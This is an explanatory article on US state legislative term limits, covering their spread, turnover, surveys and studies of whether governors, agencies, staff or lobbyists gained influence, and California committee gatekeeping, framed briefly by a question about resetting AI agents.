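# Legislative term limits, the people who stay, and what this suggests about resetting AI agents

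## What legislative term limits are and who remains when members leave

A legislative term limit is a legal cap on how long a person may serve in a legislative chamber or in the legislature as a whole. Sixteen US states have one. The caps force members out on a schedule but do not apply to most of the people who work around them, such as career staff, agency officials and lobbyists. Critics have warned since the 1990s that power would pass to these people. Their warning raises the general question of whether regularly replacing an institution's decision-makers gives control to those who stay. The same question now applies to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A reset ends an agent's session and starts a new one without the old context, which is the text the model could see while it worked. An orchestrator is the agent or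 program that divides work, assigns it to other agents and collects the results, and it may keep running when those agents are reset. It is unsettled whether resetting agents gives control to the orchestrator or to something else that persists, and the states' experience since 1990 may help answer the question.

### How the limits spread

Limits on tenure are older than the US Constitution. The Articles of Confederation contained one, some states have limited their governors since at least 1780, and the Twenty-Second Amendment has held presidents to two full terms since 1951. In state legislatures, however, pay rose, staffs grew, and members stayed longer for much of the twentieth century. Butcher (2025), in *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans?*, traces the backlash against this partly to the growing security of incumbents and partly to scandal. In 1992 the House Ethics Committee reported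 that 300 current and former members of Congress had overdrawn their accounts. In Arizona, seven state lawmakers faced charges including bribery and money laundering after an undercover agent posed as a lobbyist.

Republicans also had a partisan reason to support term limits. They had been in the minority in Congress for decades, and limits would mostly remove Democrats from long-held seats. Republicans included term limits in their national platforms of 1988 and 1992. But voters of both parties liked the idea, and they were mainly the ones who enacted it, through ballot initiatives that bypassed the legislators concerned. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, counted 18 states that passed legislative limits between 1990 and 1995, with 68 percent of the vote on average.

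California, Colorado and Oklahoma were the first states to adopt legislative term limits, in 1990. Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, report that 21 states adopted them between 1990 and 1994. That range is slightly too early for the limits now in force in Louisiana (1995), Nevada (1996) and Nebraska (2000). Idaho, Massachusetts, Oregon, Utah, Washington and Wyoming later lost their limits. According to *State legislative term limits*, an entry in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, legislatures undid the voters' decision in two of these six states and courts did so in four, mostly on technical grounds.

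The movement's larger target had been Congress, where it failed. After Republicans won the House in 1994, their leaders brought a constitutional amendment to the floor, but four versions of it fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Many states had adopted limits on their own members of Congress, but in May 1995 the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* that states have no power to add qualifications for federal office. Only some states therefore have legislative term limits. Researchers can compare these states with the rest, but the states that adopted limits are not a random sample. Most of them let citizens put laws on the ballot, and Niemi and Rulison doubted that limits would ever spread to states where incumbents would have to impose them on themselves.

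### What the laws allow

The laws differ in how many years they allow, whether they count years in each chamber separately, and whether a member who reaches the limit can ever return. The table groups the sixteen states by these rules as they stood before the November 2026 elections, using the limits listed in Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Change State Legislative Term Limits from Two to Three Consecutive Terms*.

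| Cap | May a member return to the same chamber? | States |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years per chamber | Yes, after a break | Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Maine, Montana, Nebraska (one chamber only), Ohio, South Dakota |
| 8 years per chamber | No | Missouri, North Dakota |
| 12 years per chamber | Yes, after a break | Louisiana |
| 12 years per chamber | No | Nevada |
| 12 consecutive years | Yes, after four years | Arkansas |
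| 12 years in total, in either or both chambers | No | California, Michigan, Oklahoma |

These details determine how much experience a legislature's members can build up. A member of the Florida House who reaches eight years can run for the state Senate, serve eight more there, and later return to the House. States that allow members to return usually require a two-year break, though Nebraska requires four. An Oklahoma member must leave permanently after twelve years in the two chambers combined, but can spend all twelve in one chamber. That member may know the chamber's committees and procedures better than anyone in the Florida House, where nobody can have served more than eight years in a row. A cap on total service can thus shorten careers while letting a chamber keep more expertise. Some of the original laws were stricter than any in the table, such as Michigan's first one, which allowed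 only six years in the House.

Term limits cover 2,069 of the country's 7,386 state legislative seats, or 28 percent, by Ballotpedia's count. In 2024 they barred 179 members from running again.

The list of states with term limits has changed little since the 1990s, but the terms of the laws are still in dispute. In 2022, North Dakota became the first new state in over two decades to adopt limits, when its voters approved a maximum of eight years in each chamber. Michigan's voters accepted a revision that year that their legislature had proposed. According to CSG Midwest's *Term-limits changes on November 2026 ballots in two Midwest states* (2025), the old Michigan law allowed six years in the House and eight in the Senate, fourteen in all. The new one allows twelve, but a member may spend them all in one chamber. Legislators wanted the change partly for continuity.

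North Dakota's legislators soon sought something similar. In 2025 they approved a ballot measure that would have kept the total limit at sixteen years but let members serve all of it in one chamber, instead of eight years in each. The drafters of the 2022 initiative had foreseen such a move and included a clause that forbids the legislature to propose any change to the limits. Two of the initiative's sponsors sued, and on June 25, 2026 the state's Supreme Court ordered the measure off the November ballot, leaving the original limits in place (Dalrymple, 2026, *North Dakota Supreme Court tosses ballot measure, finding term limits proposal unconstitutional*).

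In May 2025, Nebraska's senators voted 39 to 10 to put a measure on the November 3, 2026 ballot that would let them serve a third consecutive four-year term. Nebraskans rejected the same extension in 2012 by 64.6 percent to 35.4.

### How many members the limits replaced

Political scientists measure turnover as the share of a legislature's members who are new after an election. In the 1930s, turnover averaged above 50 percent across the states, and some observers already worried about inexperience. Turnover then fell for half a century, to under 25 percent in the 1980s. In *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (2004), Moncrief, Niemi and Powell compared states with and without limits through 2002 and found that term limits stopped the long decline in the 1990s.

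Turnover in some places was much more abrupt than the averages suggest. In 1998, when Michigan's limits first took effect, 60 percent of its House members were new, and a few years later 84 percent of its senators were. Some of those who left could have run again and chose not to, but either way, most members of each chamber were learning how it worked.

Shocks of that size occur mainly in the first election in which a limit takes effect, because that election removes all the long-serving members at once. Later elections mostly remove the members who reached the cap that year. In 2012, limits barred 255 legislators from running, about 14 percent of the seats at stake in the affected states, down from 23 percent in 2010. These figures include only forced departures, so total turnover was higher.

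Turnover is also a rough guide to lost experience. A representative who moves to the Senate counts as a new member there, but may have already spent eight years passing bills. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from House to Senate became 150 percent more frequent between 1994 and 2002. Niemi and Rulison also note more than twenty cases, between 1994 and 2004, of senators who reached their limit and went back to the lower house. The raw turnover percentage therefore overstates the loss, especially for senates. But it also counts the exit of a one-term member the same as that of a speaker with twenty years' service, whom a cap on tenure is certain to remove.

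Even 60 percent turnover is not far above the ordinary level of the 1930s, when legislatures managed with a majority of newcomers but had far less professional staff. In the 1990s, turnover returned to those levels in legislatures that had since grown a large permanent workforce.

### The people around a legislator

State legislatures have about 7,400 members and, by Niemi and Rulison's count, roughly 35,000 staff. That is nearly five staff for every member, though the ratio varies greatly between full-time legislatures such as California's and part-time ones that meet for a few months.

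Only some of these employees outlast the members. Nonpartisan staff, such as budget analysts and bill drafters, are career employees who serve the whole legislature, and they normally keep their jobs when the members or the majority change. Committee staff study the bills sent to one committee. In some states they are also career employees, but in others they depend on the chair or the majority party, so they can lose their jobs when term limits force the chair out. Personal staff work for one member and lose their jobs when that member leaves, unless another member hires them. In California, Proposition 140, the initiative that created the state's term limits, also cut the legislature's spending on staff.

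Party leaders, such as the speaker of a house or the majority leader of a senate, direct the flow of bills and often the assignment of committee seats. They are members too, so term limits also apply to them. The Cato Institute found that limits tend to weaken both legislative leadership and the seniority system, and it regarded this as a merit.

Outside the legislature, the governor typically proposes a budget and can veto bills. Governors do not stay for long either, and many face term limits. Career officials in the executive agencies remain when a new governor takes office. New legislators have to question these officials, who carry out the laws, write the detailed rules under them and supply much of the information that legislators use to judge whether a programme works.

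Finally, lobbyists are paid advocates for companies, unions, associations and local governments. No law limits how long they can work in the capitol. A lobbyist who has followed insurance bills for two decades may be the only person in a committee room who remembers why an earlier bill failed. This is part of institutional memory, the knowledge of past decisions, procedures and promises that an organisation can still draw on.

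Members who reach their limit seldom give up politics. Many run for the other chamber or for local office, and some take staff jobs in the legislature they just left.

### What supporters hoped for and what critics predicted

Supporters of term limits argued that elections no longer held legislators in check. Incumbents had name recognition, staff and donors, and they kept winning even after scandals. Butcher quotes Paul Jacob, a campaigner for limits, as saying that voters had come to see that "they cannot change things at the polls". Supporters expected limits to open up seats, which would lead to real contests and a greater variety of legislators, including more women and members of ethnic minorities. They also expected the newcomers to be citizens who took a break from ordinary life to serve. With no political career to protect, these legislators would have less reason to court the organised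 interests that help incumbents win again.

Several of these hopes went largely unmet. Niemi and Rulison found that the share of women and minority legislators was no higher in states with limits, except in some districts where limits sped up a change already under way among the voters. Nationally, women's share of seats rose from about 10 to 20 percent in the fifteen years before term limits and only to about 24 percent in the fifteen years after. Limits also didn't bring in political amateurs, since new members had at least as much experience in elected office as newcomers elsewhere and were just as interested in staying in politics. The effect on competition is mixed. Limits open seats, but Butcher reports that sitting members in these states rarely face challengers, presumably because an ambitious rival can wait a few years for the seat to fall vacant. More evidence supports the hope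 that limits would help the party out of power. Republicans gained seats in most of the states with limits, and though these gains were at first too small to be statistically significant, they grew over time.

Critics accepted that the limits would remove entrenched politicians but asked who would be left. They argued that a legislature of beginners would know less about budgets and procedure than the people it was supposed to direct, and would rely on staff to explain the process and lobbyists to explain the issues. It would also be less able to stand up to a governor backed by a whole administration. They therefore expected the reform to damage the branch of government closest to the voters and benefit people whom voters cannot remove, or can remove only by electing a new governor. The argument has changed little in thirty years. In 2025 Civic Nebraska, a group that backs the proposed third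 term, complained that under the present rule "lobbyists and unelected staff become the long-term holders of institutional knowledge".

Supporters and critics agreed that long service creates long relationships between members and lobbyists, but they made opposite forecasts about the effect of term limits. Supporters thought those relationships corrupted members, so cutting them short would free the legislature. Critics thought inexperienced members would need lobbyists more. Both effects could be real, in which case the outcome depends on which is larger. The dispute about staff and agencies concerned a single effect, since critics predicted that they would gain influence and supporters mostly denied it.

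In an early assessment, the Cato Institute concluded that critics had been wrong on every count and that term limits had not strengthened interest groups, state bureaucracies or legislative staffs. The assessment drew on experience up to about the end of 2000. By then the limits had not yet forced out any members in Oklahoma, Louisiana, Nebraska or Nevada, and they had been in effect for one or two elections in most of the other states with limits.

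## What it means to say that power shifted, and how researchers measure it

The Cato Institute and the critics disagreed partly about the facts and partly about what "power" means. The word can refer to a lobbyist's access to a new member, outright control of that member's vote, or anything in between. A stricter definition is that an actor has influence over a decision to the extent that the decision would have come out differently if the actor had wanted something else. By this definition, an adviser can sit in every meeting and have no influence. If members drop bills that they expect the governor to veto, the governor can have a great deal of influence without attending any meetings.

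### Influence, reliance and control

Suppose a new committee chair asks the legislature's budget analyst what a hospital funding bill would cost. The chair has consulted the analyst, but may also consult six other people. If the chair cannot check the estimate and copies it into the committee's report, the chair is relying on the analyst. If the committee then drops the bill, but would have kept it if the analyst had favored it and chosen a lower figure, the analyst has changed the outcome. That change goes against the chair's wishes if the chair would have wanted the bill to pass after learning how shaky the estimate was.

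Critics warned that unelected people would take control, which is the last of these situations, but much of the evidence is about consultation and reliance. Relying on an adviser often helps the chair, since a sound estimate makes it possible to do what the chair already wanted. The chair loses control only when the adviser wants something different and the chair cannot tell.

Frequency of contact is an even weaker sign of a shift in power. *Limiting More Than Terms?* (Hardwick 2024) surveyed the heads of state agencies and found that term limits do not change how often legislators and bureaucrats deal with each other. Influence may still have shifted, because an agency head may meet legislators as often as before but face much easier questions.

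It also matters whether a gain is relative or absolute. Relative influence is one actor's sway over decisions compared with another's. Suppose insiders rate the governor's influence at five out of seven both before and after term limits, while the speaker's rating falls from six to four. The governor now has more influence than the speaker, but may have no more than before. If the speaker can no longer block the governor's bills, the governor has gained in absolute terms too. But the speaker's loss may instead benefit ordinary members, or nobody, as when a disorganised chamber passes a bill that no one quite intended.

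### Opinions, records and money

Researchers cannot rerun a legislative session with a different governor, so they measure influence indirectly, most often by asking insiders. In *Who's the boss?*, an article on one such survey, legislative staff rated each actor from one (no influence) to seven (dictates policy). Majority party leaders scored 5.9, lobbyists and interest groups 4.8, agency staff 4.0 and minority party leaders 3.0. Insiders see bargaining that leaves no written trace, but they may confuse influence with visibility or repeat what everyone in the capitol believes. They may also misjudge their own group's influence. The staff in this survey rated partisan staff among the less influential actors.

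Records of behaviour depend less on impressions. The Public Policy Institute of California (2004), for example, examined how the state's legislature screened bills and changed budgets. Such records can show that a legislature changed less of a governor's budget than it used to, but not why. The governor may have become stronger, or may have asked only for what the legislature would accept.

Money is a third kind of evidence. Researchers can track campaign contributions, or use public registers to count the clients who pay lobbyists. Both measures assume that people who want something from government pay those who can deliver it. *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures* (Apollonio and La Raja, 2006) explicitly assumes that contributions are payments for policy favours, so a legislator who attracts more money presumably has more power. If donors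 mainly want to keep like-minded people in office, the amounts reflect ideology and close races more than power. Contributions to legislators also don't directly measure the power of budget analysts or agency officials.

Some studies combine methods. The University of Akron's Bliss Institute studied Ohio using government documents, three opinion surveys and more than fifty hours of interviews, and concluded that the balance of power in the state had shifted. Combining methods gives a fuller picture of one capitol, but researchers need to compare states to tell whether term limits caused the shift.

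### The surveys of all fifty states

The broadest comparison comes from a survey by the political scientists John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief, publicly documented in *2002 State Legislative Survey* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2008). In February 2002 they mailed questionnaires to all 7,430 state legislators in the country's 99 chambers. They sent reminders in March and May, and 40.1 percent of the legislators, or about 3,000 people, responded. The survey asked, among other things, how much influence party leaders, staff and others had in determining legislative outcomes. It did not ask whether anyone used that influence against the legislature's wishes.

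Some kinds of legislators were more likely to reply than others, so the researchers estimated each respondent's chance of replying from personal and political characteristics, and gave more weight to those who had been unlikely to reply. A member with a 25 percent chance of replying would count twice as much as one with a 50 percent chance. This corrects for differences the researchers could observe, but it would not correct the results if members who resented term limits replied more often than otherwise similar colleagues who didn't resent them.

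Powell (2019), in *Testimony of Lynda W. Powell*, explained the statistical model to a US Senate subcommittee. For the influence of a given actor, it has roughly this form:

rating = a + b₁ × (limits adopted but not yet in effect) + b₂ × (limits in effect) + b₃ × (limits struck down) + controls

Each of the three terms in brackets equals one for members of a chamber in that situation and zero for everyone else. Chambers that never had limits are the baseline, so b₂ measures how much higher or lower members rated an actor where limits were already forcing people out. The difference between b₂ and b₁ isolates what changes once members start to leave. The controls include the legislator's party, the chamber, and the size and population of the district.

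The researchers published the main results in a 2006 article subtitled *A New Survey of the 50 States*. The table combines those results with Powell's account of when each change occurred. The entries for staff and interest groups come from Wikisum's *Term limits in the state legislatures*, unsigned student notes on a 2003 conference draft of the article.

| Actor | Influence under term limits | When the change came |
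|---|---|---|
| Governors | Higher | Once limits forced members out |
| Agencies and civil servants | Higher | Once limits forced members out |
| Majority party leaders | Lower | Mostly on adoption, with a modest further fall later |
| Committee chairs | Lower | Partly on adoption, much more once limits forced members out |
| Legislative staff | About the same | No clear change |
| Interest groups | About the same | No clear change |

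Some of these results are better supported than others. The governor's gain appears in the notes on the draft, the published article and Powell's testimony. The gain for agencies appears in the article and the testimony, but the notes list bureaucrats among the actors whose influence had hardly changed. Either the estimate changed between draft and publication or the note-taker made a mistake. The results for staff and interest groups have the weakest support because they depend on those notes, though the article's summary also mentions no gain for either.

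Powell called the gain for governors and civil servants "considerable" and placed it among the project's strongest findings. The size of such a gain is hard to interpret, however, because a rise in an average rating does not measure how many bills or budget lines turned out differently.

The timing of these shifts is more informative. Powell argued that party leaders control members through future rewards and punishments, which lose their force once everyone knows when the leader must leave. Colleagues defer to committee chairs for their expertise, which is lost when the chair leaves. The governor's gain also came late, so Powell inferred that it resulted from the loss of long-serving members rather than from changed incentives among those still in office.

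### An earlier survey and a different set of witnesses

An earlier survey complicates this account of the timing. In the spring of 1995, before limits had barred anyone from running again, Carey, Niemi and Powell sent a questionnaire to every state senator, about three-quarters of lower-house members, and former members who had served in 1993 or 1994 (*State Legislative Survey and Contextual Data, 1995*, 2000). Nearly 3,000 people replied, or 47 percent, including more than 2,000 sitting legislators. The researchers asked about the relative influence of various actors and how it had recently changed. They later interviewed 22 legislative leaders in four states with limits.

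In the book that followed, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and Powell concluded that power appeared to be moving away from majority party leaders and "toward governors and possibly legislative staffers". Governors therefore seemed to be gaining power before the veterans had left. This is consistent with the 2002 result, since a small early gain could have grown much larger after the veterans left, but it weakens the inference that their departure explains the whole change. That inference also relies on a comparison with states whose limits had not yet taken effect, and by 2002 there were relatively few of them.

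The early survey is also one source of the claim that staff gain power. *Term Limits*, a University of Chicago research guide (Fowler 2024), lists staff among those who gain influence relative to legislators. One of the two works it cites for this is the researchers' 1998 article on the 1995 data. The researchers qualified the claim with "possibly", but the guide omits that qualification.

*Institutional Change in American Politics*, edited by Kurtz, Cain and Niemi (2007), presents findings from the Joint Project on Term Limits. The project surveyed a different group, "knowledgeable observers" who included legislative and executive staff, lobbyists and reporters. It asked observers in states with and without limits how their legislature had changed over roughly ten years. Niemi and Rulison report that, like the legislators, observers in states with limits attributed more influence over policy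 to governors and civil servants than observers in other states did.

This agreement matters because the observers had watched the change happen, while many legislators had not. But some of the observers worked for the actors whose influence was in question. The sponsors also had a stake in the findings. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006) identifies them as three non-partisan organisations that support state lawmakers. One of them, the National Conference of State Legislatures, also arranged the funding for the 2002 survey. Such organisations have reason to notice when legislatures lose power, although nearly a dozen outside political scientists contributed to the project.

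The two groups of witnesses agreed less on other questions. In 2002, members in chambers with limits told researchers that they put the needs of the whole state, and their own conscience, ahead of their district's interests more often than other legislators did, but the Joint Project's editors concluded that these members were less attentive to statewide needs. Niemi and Rulison also mention a study of recorded votes in which the political scientist Gerald Wright found no sign that members under term limits represented their districts less faithfully. What legislators say about their own priorities may thus be a poor guide to their conduct. This problem may affect their ratings of the governor less, since there they are judging someone else.

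### Did term limits cause the shift?

This evidence shows that people in states with term limits describe their governments differently, but it is harder to show that the limits caused the difference. Mooney (2009), in *Term Limits as a Boon to Legislative Scholarship*, argued that researchers have exceptional advantages for testing theories about legislatures because only some states adopted limits. However, those states did not adopt limits at random, and whatever led them to do so may also have affected the balance of power there.

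Political interests may have played a part in the decision to adopt term limits. *Strategic Institutional Choice* (López and Jewell, 2005) studied the limits that states tried to place on their own members of Congress. It found that measures of a state's relative influence in Congress helped predict its decision, after allowing for differences in access to direct democracy. Limits on state legislators may have had other causes, but the voters who adopted them were also responding to conditions around them. The Wikisum notes raise the possibility that governors were already stronger in these states and that this somehow helped bring about the limits, which would complicate the survey's main result.

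The survey contains a partial answer in the chambers whose limits courts or legislatures had struck down. These states had wanted limits too, so if the same underlying conditions explained both that wish and the strength of governors, governors should look strong there as well. But Powell describes this category as small, so the comparison can rule out only fairly large differences.

Another worry is that respondents already knew the popular story about term limits. Critics had been predicting a weaker legislature for a decade. In 2003, the Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing* described California's lobbyists as "impromptu tutors" to new members and cited a 2001 study in which 74 percent of lobbyists said that legislators knew less about the issues than before term limits. A legislator who had heard that governors would gain power might well report that they had.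 But the same story also predicted gains for lobbyists and staff. Respondents who were only repeating it should have reported those gains too, and the notes on the draft record no such pattern. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the executive's reported gain, although the predictions may still have influenced how respondents saw the governor.

A subtler problem is that inexperience can affect legislators' answers. Someone first elected in 2000 cannot remember how the chamber worked in 1990, and a new member anywhere may find the governor formidable. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing newcomers and old-timers in states with and without limits. Powell gives an example from the 1995 survey, which measured time spent securing government money for the district on a five-point scale where lower numbers mean more time. Relative to old-timers in states without limits,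 newcomers in those states scored −0.17, while in states with limits old-timers scored 0.25 and newcomers 0.31. Newcomers in states with limits spent less time on this than newcomers elsewhere, and inexperience alone cannot explain the difference of about half a point.

When legislators rate a governor, the same comparison can separate newcomers' views from the effect of limits. But newcomers don't remember the period before limits, so researchers need measurements from both periods to see what changed.

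### What comparisons over time add

A before-and-after design compares the same state before and after a reform, which controls for the state's permanent features, such as a constitution that favours the governor. It does not control for changes that would have happened anyway. A difference-in-differences design accounts for those changes by subtracting the change in states without the reform from the change in states with it.

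Apollonio and La Raja applied this kind of comparison to campaign money, using contributions to sitting legislators in two elections in each of eight states. In Arizona, California, Florida and Maine, term limits took effect between the two elections. Iowa, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin had no limits in effect, though Massachusetts and Washington had earlier passed limits that did not last. The amounts below are in 2002 dollars per thousand residents of the legislator's district.

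| Average contributions to | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incumbents, states with limits | $983 | $690 | −$293 |
| All incumbents, states without limits | $763 | $891 | +$128 |
| Party leaders, states with limits | $2,646 | $1,196 | −$1,450 |
| Party leaders, states without limits | $1,420 | $2,516 | +$1,096 |

For all incumbents, the difference between the two changes is −$421. After controlling for other factors, Apollonio and La Raja estimated a fall of $517 in lower houses and $169 in upper houses, though the upper-house estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They concluded that term limits spread power more evenly within a chamber and may move some of it to the senate, where the experienced members go. They also expected the legislature to lose power to the governor and the bureaucracy, but they could not test this with data on contributions to legislators.

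The estimate for party leaders depends heavily on the comparison states. The difference is −$2,546, and more than two-fifths of it comes from the rise in states without limits. It measures the effect of term limits only if leaders in the four states with limits would otherwise have seen the same rise. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and they cannot check it with only one election before the reform. The gaps between elections also varied, from fourteen years in California to two in Florida.

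The money is also hard to interpret. In earlier work on the tobacco industry, Apollonio and two colleagues found that companies spent as much after term limits as before, but divided it among more legislators and gained access by doing so. A leader's share can therefore shrink without donors losing anything.

Parallel trends are doubtful for other outcomes as well. Fowler found signs that term limits slow economic growth but called the evidence only suggestive, because states tended to adopt limits when their economies were already in decline. That decline might have continued without them. A legislature discredited by scandal may likewise have been losing influence to the governor before voters adopted term limits.

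One response to this problem is the synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen to closely track the reforming state in the years before the reform. Researchers then check whether the two diverge afterward. In *Do Term Limits Restrain State Fiscal Policy?*, Keele, Malhotra and McCubbins (2013) applied both this method and difference-in-differences to the reforms of the 1990s and found little evidence that term limits restrained state fiscal policy.

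That finding counts against the claim that term limits reliably bring budgets under control, but it is weaker evidence about who decides. Governors and legislatures may want similar totals, so power could shift between them without much effect on overall taxing or spending. A more direct test compares what the governor proposed with what the legislature enacted.

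## Lost experience, short horizons and broken relationships: why replacement could move power

Term limits change a legislature in at least three ways. Members know less about the job, they expect to leave before many of their decisions take effect, and they have had less time to build working relationships. Each change could move power to different people, so who gains may depend on which has the largest effect.

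### Who would gain from each change

If lost experience is the main reason power shifts, it should go to people who know what the new members don't. These could be budget analysts, agency officials, lobbyists or veterans in the other chamber. Their gain should be largest on subjects that take years to learn, such as water policy, and should shrink as the new members learn. It should appear only after the experienced members have left.

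Short horizons could move power even when members are experienced. A time horizon is how far ahead a person expects to hold the post, and so to live with the results of a decision. A member with twenty years' service and one year left knows a great deal, but has little reason to spend that year studying an agency's accounts, or to offend a colleague by blocking a bill whose costs will arrive in a decade. Power should then go to people who can wait, such as agency officials who expect to outlast the member, and to people with something to offer soon, such as a future employer. Governors should gain less from this, since many of them face term limits too.

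Broken relationships matter because legislators trade votes and promises over several sessions and need to know whom they can trust. These bargains become harder when strangers replace colleagues, and anyone who can still bring members together, such as a Speaker, may become more important. Lobbyists should gain influence when legislators have less experience, but lose some when their own ties to legislators are broken.

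The changes can also reinforce each other. The political scientist Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson told Michigan Public (2017) that inexperienced members with short horizons "concentrate on things they can fix easily and quickly" and then have to work out where to get information on how to fix them. To separate the effects of inexperience and short horizons, researchers need legislators who are inexperienced but expect to stay, or experienced but about to leave.

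### A test in California's two chambers

California had both kinds in the late 1990s. Proposition 140 originally allowed six years in the Assembly, the lower house, and eight in the Senate. By November 1996 it had removed every Assembly member who had served continuously since 1990. Few of the newcomers had worked in state government, but they could serve up to fourteen years in the legislature if they later won Senate seats. By contrast, 90 percent of senators in 2001 had already served in the Assembly, and few could move to another seat in the legislature when their terms ended.

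Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, used this contrast to study gatekeeping, in which committees stop bills sent to them. Many people in the state capitol had told them that committees no longer stopped bad bills, but disagreed about why. Some thought new members could not recognise a bad bill. Others thought members who would soon leave preferred to please their colleagues, since they would not have to deal with the consequences. Gatekeeping should have fallen most in the Assembly if inexperience was to blame, and most in the Senate if short horizons were.

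The researchers chose two sessions from before Proposition 140 and two from after it had removed many veterans, and matched them on party control. In 1987–88 and 1997–98, Democrats held both chambers and the governor was a Republican. In 1979–80 and 1999–2000, Democrats held both chambers and the governorship. The matching makes it less likely that a change in party control explains a change in the committees' behaviour.

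In each session they followed the Judiciary, Natural Resources, Labor and Education committees of both chambers. For each committee they drew a random sample of about 30 Assembly bills and 30 Senate bills, 1,888 in total, and traced what happened to them. The table shows the percentage that died in committee, including the few that their authors withdrew.

| Committees | Bills they heard | Before limits | After limits | Change in points |
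|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Assembly bills | 36.3% | 23.3% | −13.0 |
| Assembly | Senate bills | 16.8% | 12.4% | −4.4 |
| Assembly | All | 26.6% | 18.2% | −8.4 |
| Senate | Senate bills | 28.9% | 23.3% | −5.6 |
| Senate | Assembly bills | 13.0% | 6.3% | −6.7 |
| Senate | All | 21.0% | 14.8% | −6.2 |
| Both chambers | All | 23.8% | 16.5% | −7.3 |

Gatekeeping clearly fell. Cain and Kousser blamed inexperience more than short horizons, for two reasons. The fall was larger in the Assembly, where members were new, and senators remained almost as tough on each other's bills as before, with a fall of 5.6 points that was not statistically significant. If senators had been doing favours for their colleagues, the fall should have been largest on those bills.

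The numbers support this conclusion only weakly. The Assembly's committees started from a higher level, and the proportional falls were nearly the same, 32 percent in the Assembly and 30 percent in the Senate. Cain and Kousser did not test whether the two falls differed. The difference is 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about seven points, given roughly 470 bills per chamber in each period. Among bills that began in the same chamber, the Assembly's fall was 7.4 points larger than the Senate's, but that comparison uses half as many bills and has a margin of error of about eleven points.

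The Senate's treatment of Assembly bills also fits the theory poorly. These bills had been screened less carefully than before, so experienced senators should have found more of them to reject. Instead, the share they stopped fell by half, possibly because senators had begun to rewrite weak Assembly bills rather than kill them.

The test is also limited because the chambers differed in more than their members' experience and horizons. For example, committee staff stayed longer in the Senate than in the Assembly, so the Assembly's weaker screening may partly reflect less experienced staff.

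Fewer bills died in committee, but the share that became law did not rise by a similar amount. Cain and Kousser found that appropriations committees, which review a bill's cost, took over some of the screening, as did governors through their vetoes. The shift to governors would be a transfer of power, since they would be making decisions that committees used to make. But the veto totals are mixed. They rose from 124 to 608 between the two sessions with a Democratic governor, and fell from 603 to 548 between the two with a Republican one. Governors also differ in how readily they veto bills, regardless of who sits in the legislature.

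### One committee under two chairs

Cain and Kousser then looked for a link between the experience of individual chairs and the work of their committees. Their main example is the Assembly's labor committee. Bill Lockyer chaired it in 1979–80, after about seven years in the Assembly. Darrell Steinberg became chair immediately after winning his first term in November 1998. Both worked with a Democratic legislature and governor.

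| Sampled bills | Lockyer, 1979–80 | Steinberg, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills sent to the committee | 60 | 50 |
| Bills the committee passed | 46 | 43 |
| Share stopped | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Bills the committee amended | 20 | 13 |
| Later amendments in other Assembly committees | 9 | 14 |
| Later amendments on the Assembly floor | 4 | 12 |
| Assembly bills that reached the Senate | 18 | 14 |
| Amendments to those bills in the Senate | 19 | 25 |

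Steinberg's committee stopped fewer bills, and the ones it passed needed more work later. The Senate amended its Assembly bills nearly twice on average, compared with about once for those from Lockyer's committee. Lockyer was also new to the chair and had never served on the committee. So if experience explains the difference, it was general experience of the legislature, such as knowing how to read a bill and whom to believe, rather than years of work on labor law.

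This is still a comparison of two people. If five more of Steinberg's fifty bills had failed, the gap in the share of bills stopped would have disappeared. Later amendments can also happen because other members respected a new chair less, even if the committee's work was just as good.

The gap is wider between a second pair of chairs. The Assembly's judiciary committee stopped 35.6 percent of its sampled bills in 1979–80 under Jack Fenton, who was in his eighth term, but 15 percent in 1997–98 under Martha Escutia, who had not sat on the committee before. However, Fenton's session had a Democratic governor and Escutia's a Republican one, so this comparison is less closely matched, and therefore weaker, than the rest of the study.

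New members could still pass bills. Cain and Kousser compared the Assembly members first elected in 1986 and 1996 and found that both groups got slightly more than half of their bills through the legislature in their first few terms. Inexperience seems to have damaged the legislature's ability to judge bills more than new members' ability to pass their own. The two are connected, because bills pass more easily when committees stop fewer of them.

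### Rewriting by the more experienced chamber

The committees amended about half the bills they passed, both before and after term limits. But after term limits, the second chamber later amended 87.8 percent of the bills that Assembly committees had heard, up from 71.8 percent. For bills that Senate committees had heard, that share fell slightly, from 79.0 to 74.6 percent.

Cain and Kousser call the most drastic form of rewriting "hijacking." Someone other than the original author replaces a bill's entire contents, often in the last days of a session, and the new text skips most of the hearings an ordinary bill goes through. To find hijacked bills, a research assistant looked for bills whose subject had changed to a different part of the legal code after they left their first chamber, then read the text to confirm that none of the old language remained.

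Senators hijacked 119 Assembly bills in 1993–94 and 162 in 1997–98, an increase from 3.1 to 5.8 percent of all Assembly bills introduced. The share of Senate bills that the Assembly hijacked hardly changed, going from 2.6 to 2.3 percent. Senate committee chairs had by then served in the legislature nearly four times as long as Assembly chairs, so power appeared to be moving to the more experienced chamber.

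That reading depends on how one calculates the rate. The number of hijacked Assembly bills grew by only 36 percent, and the rate nearly doubled because Assembly members also introduced about a thousand fewer bills. But a chamber can hijack only the bills that reach it from the other chamber. As a share of those bills, hijackings rose from 5.0 to 8.9 percent for Assembly bills and from 3.9 to 6.9 percent for Senate bills, a similar proportional increase. The Senate figure relies on a reported fall from 1,422 to 741 in the number of bills sent to the Assembly, which is steep enough to question. If it is right, hijacking became more common in both chambers, and experience does not explain which chamber did it more.

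The study also has a weak baseline. Full electronic records begin only in 1993, three years after voters approved Proposition 140, so it cannot show how often senators hijacked bills before term limits existed.

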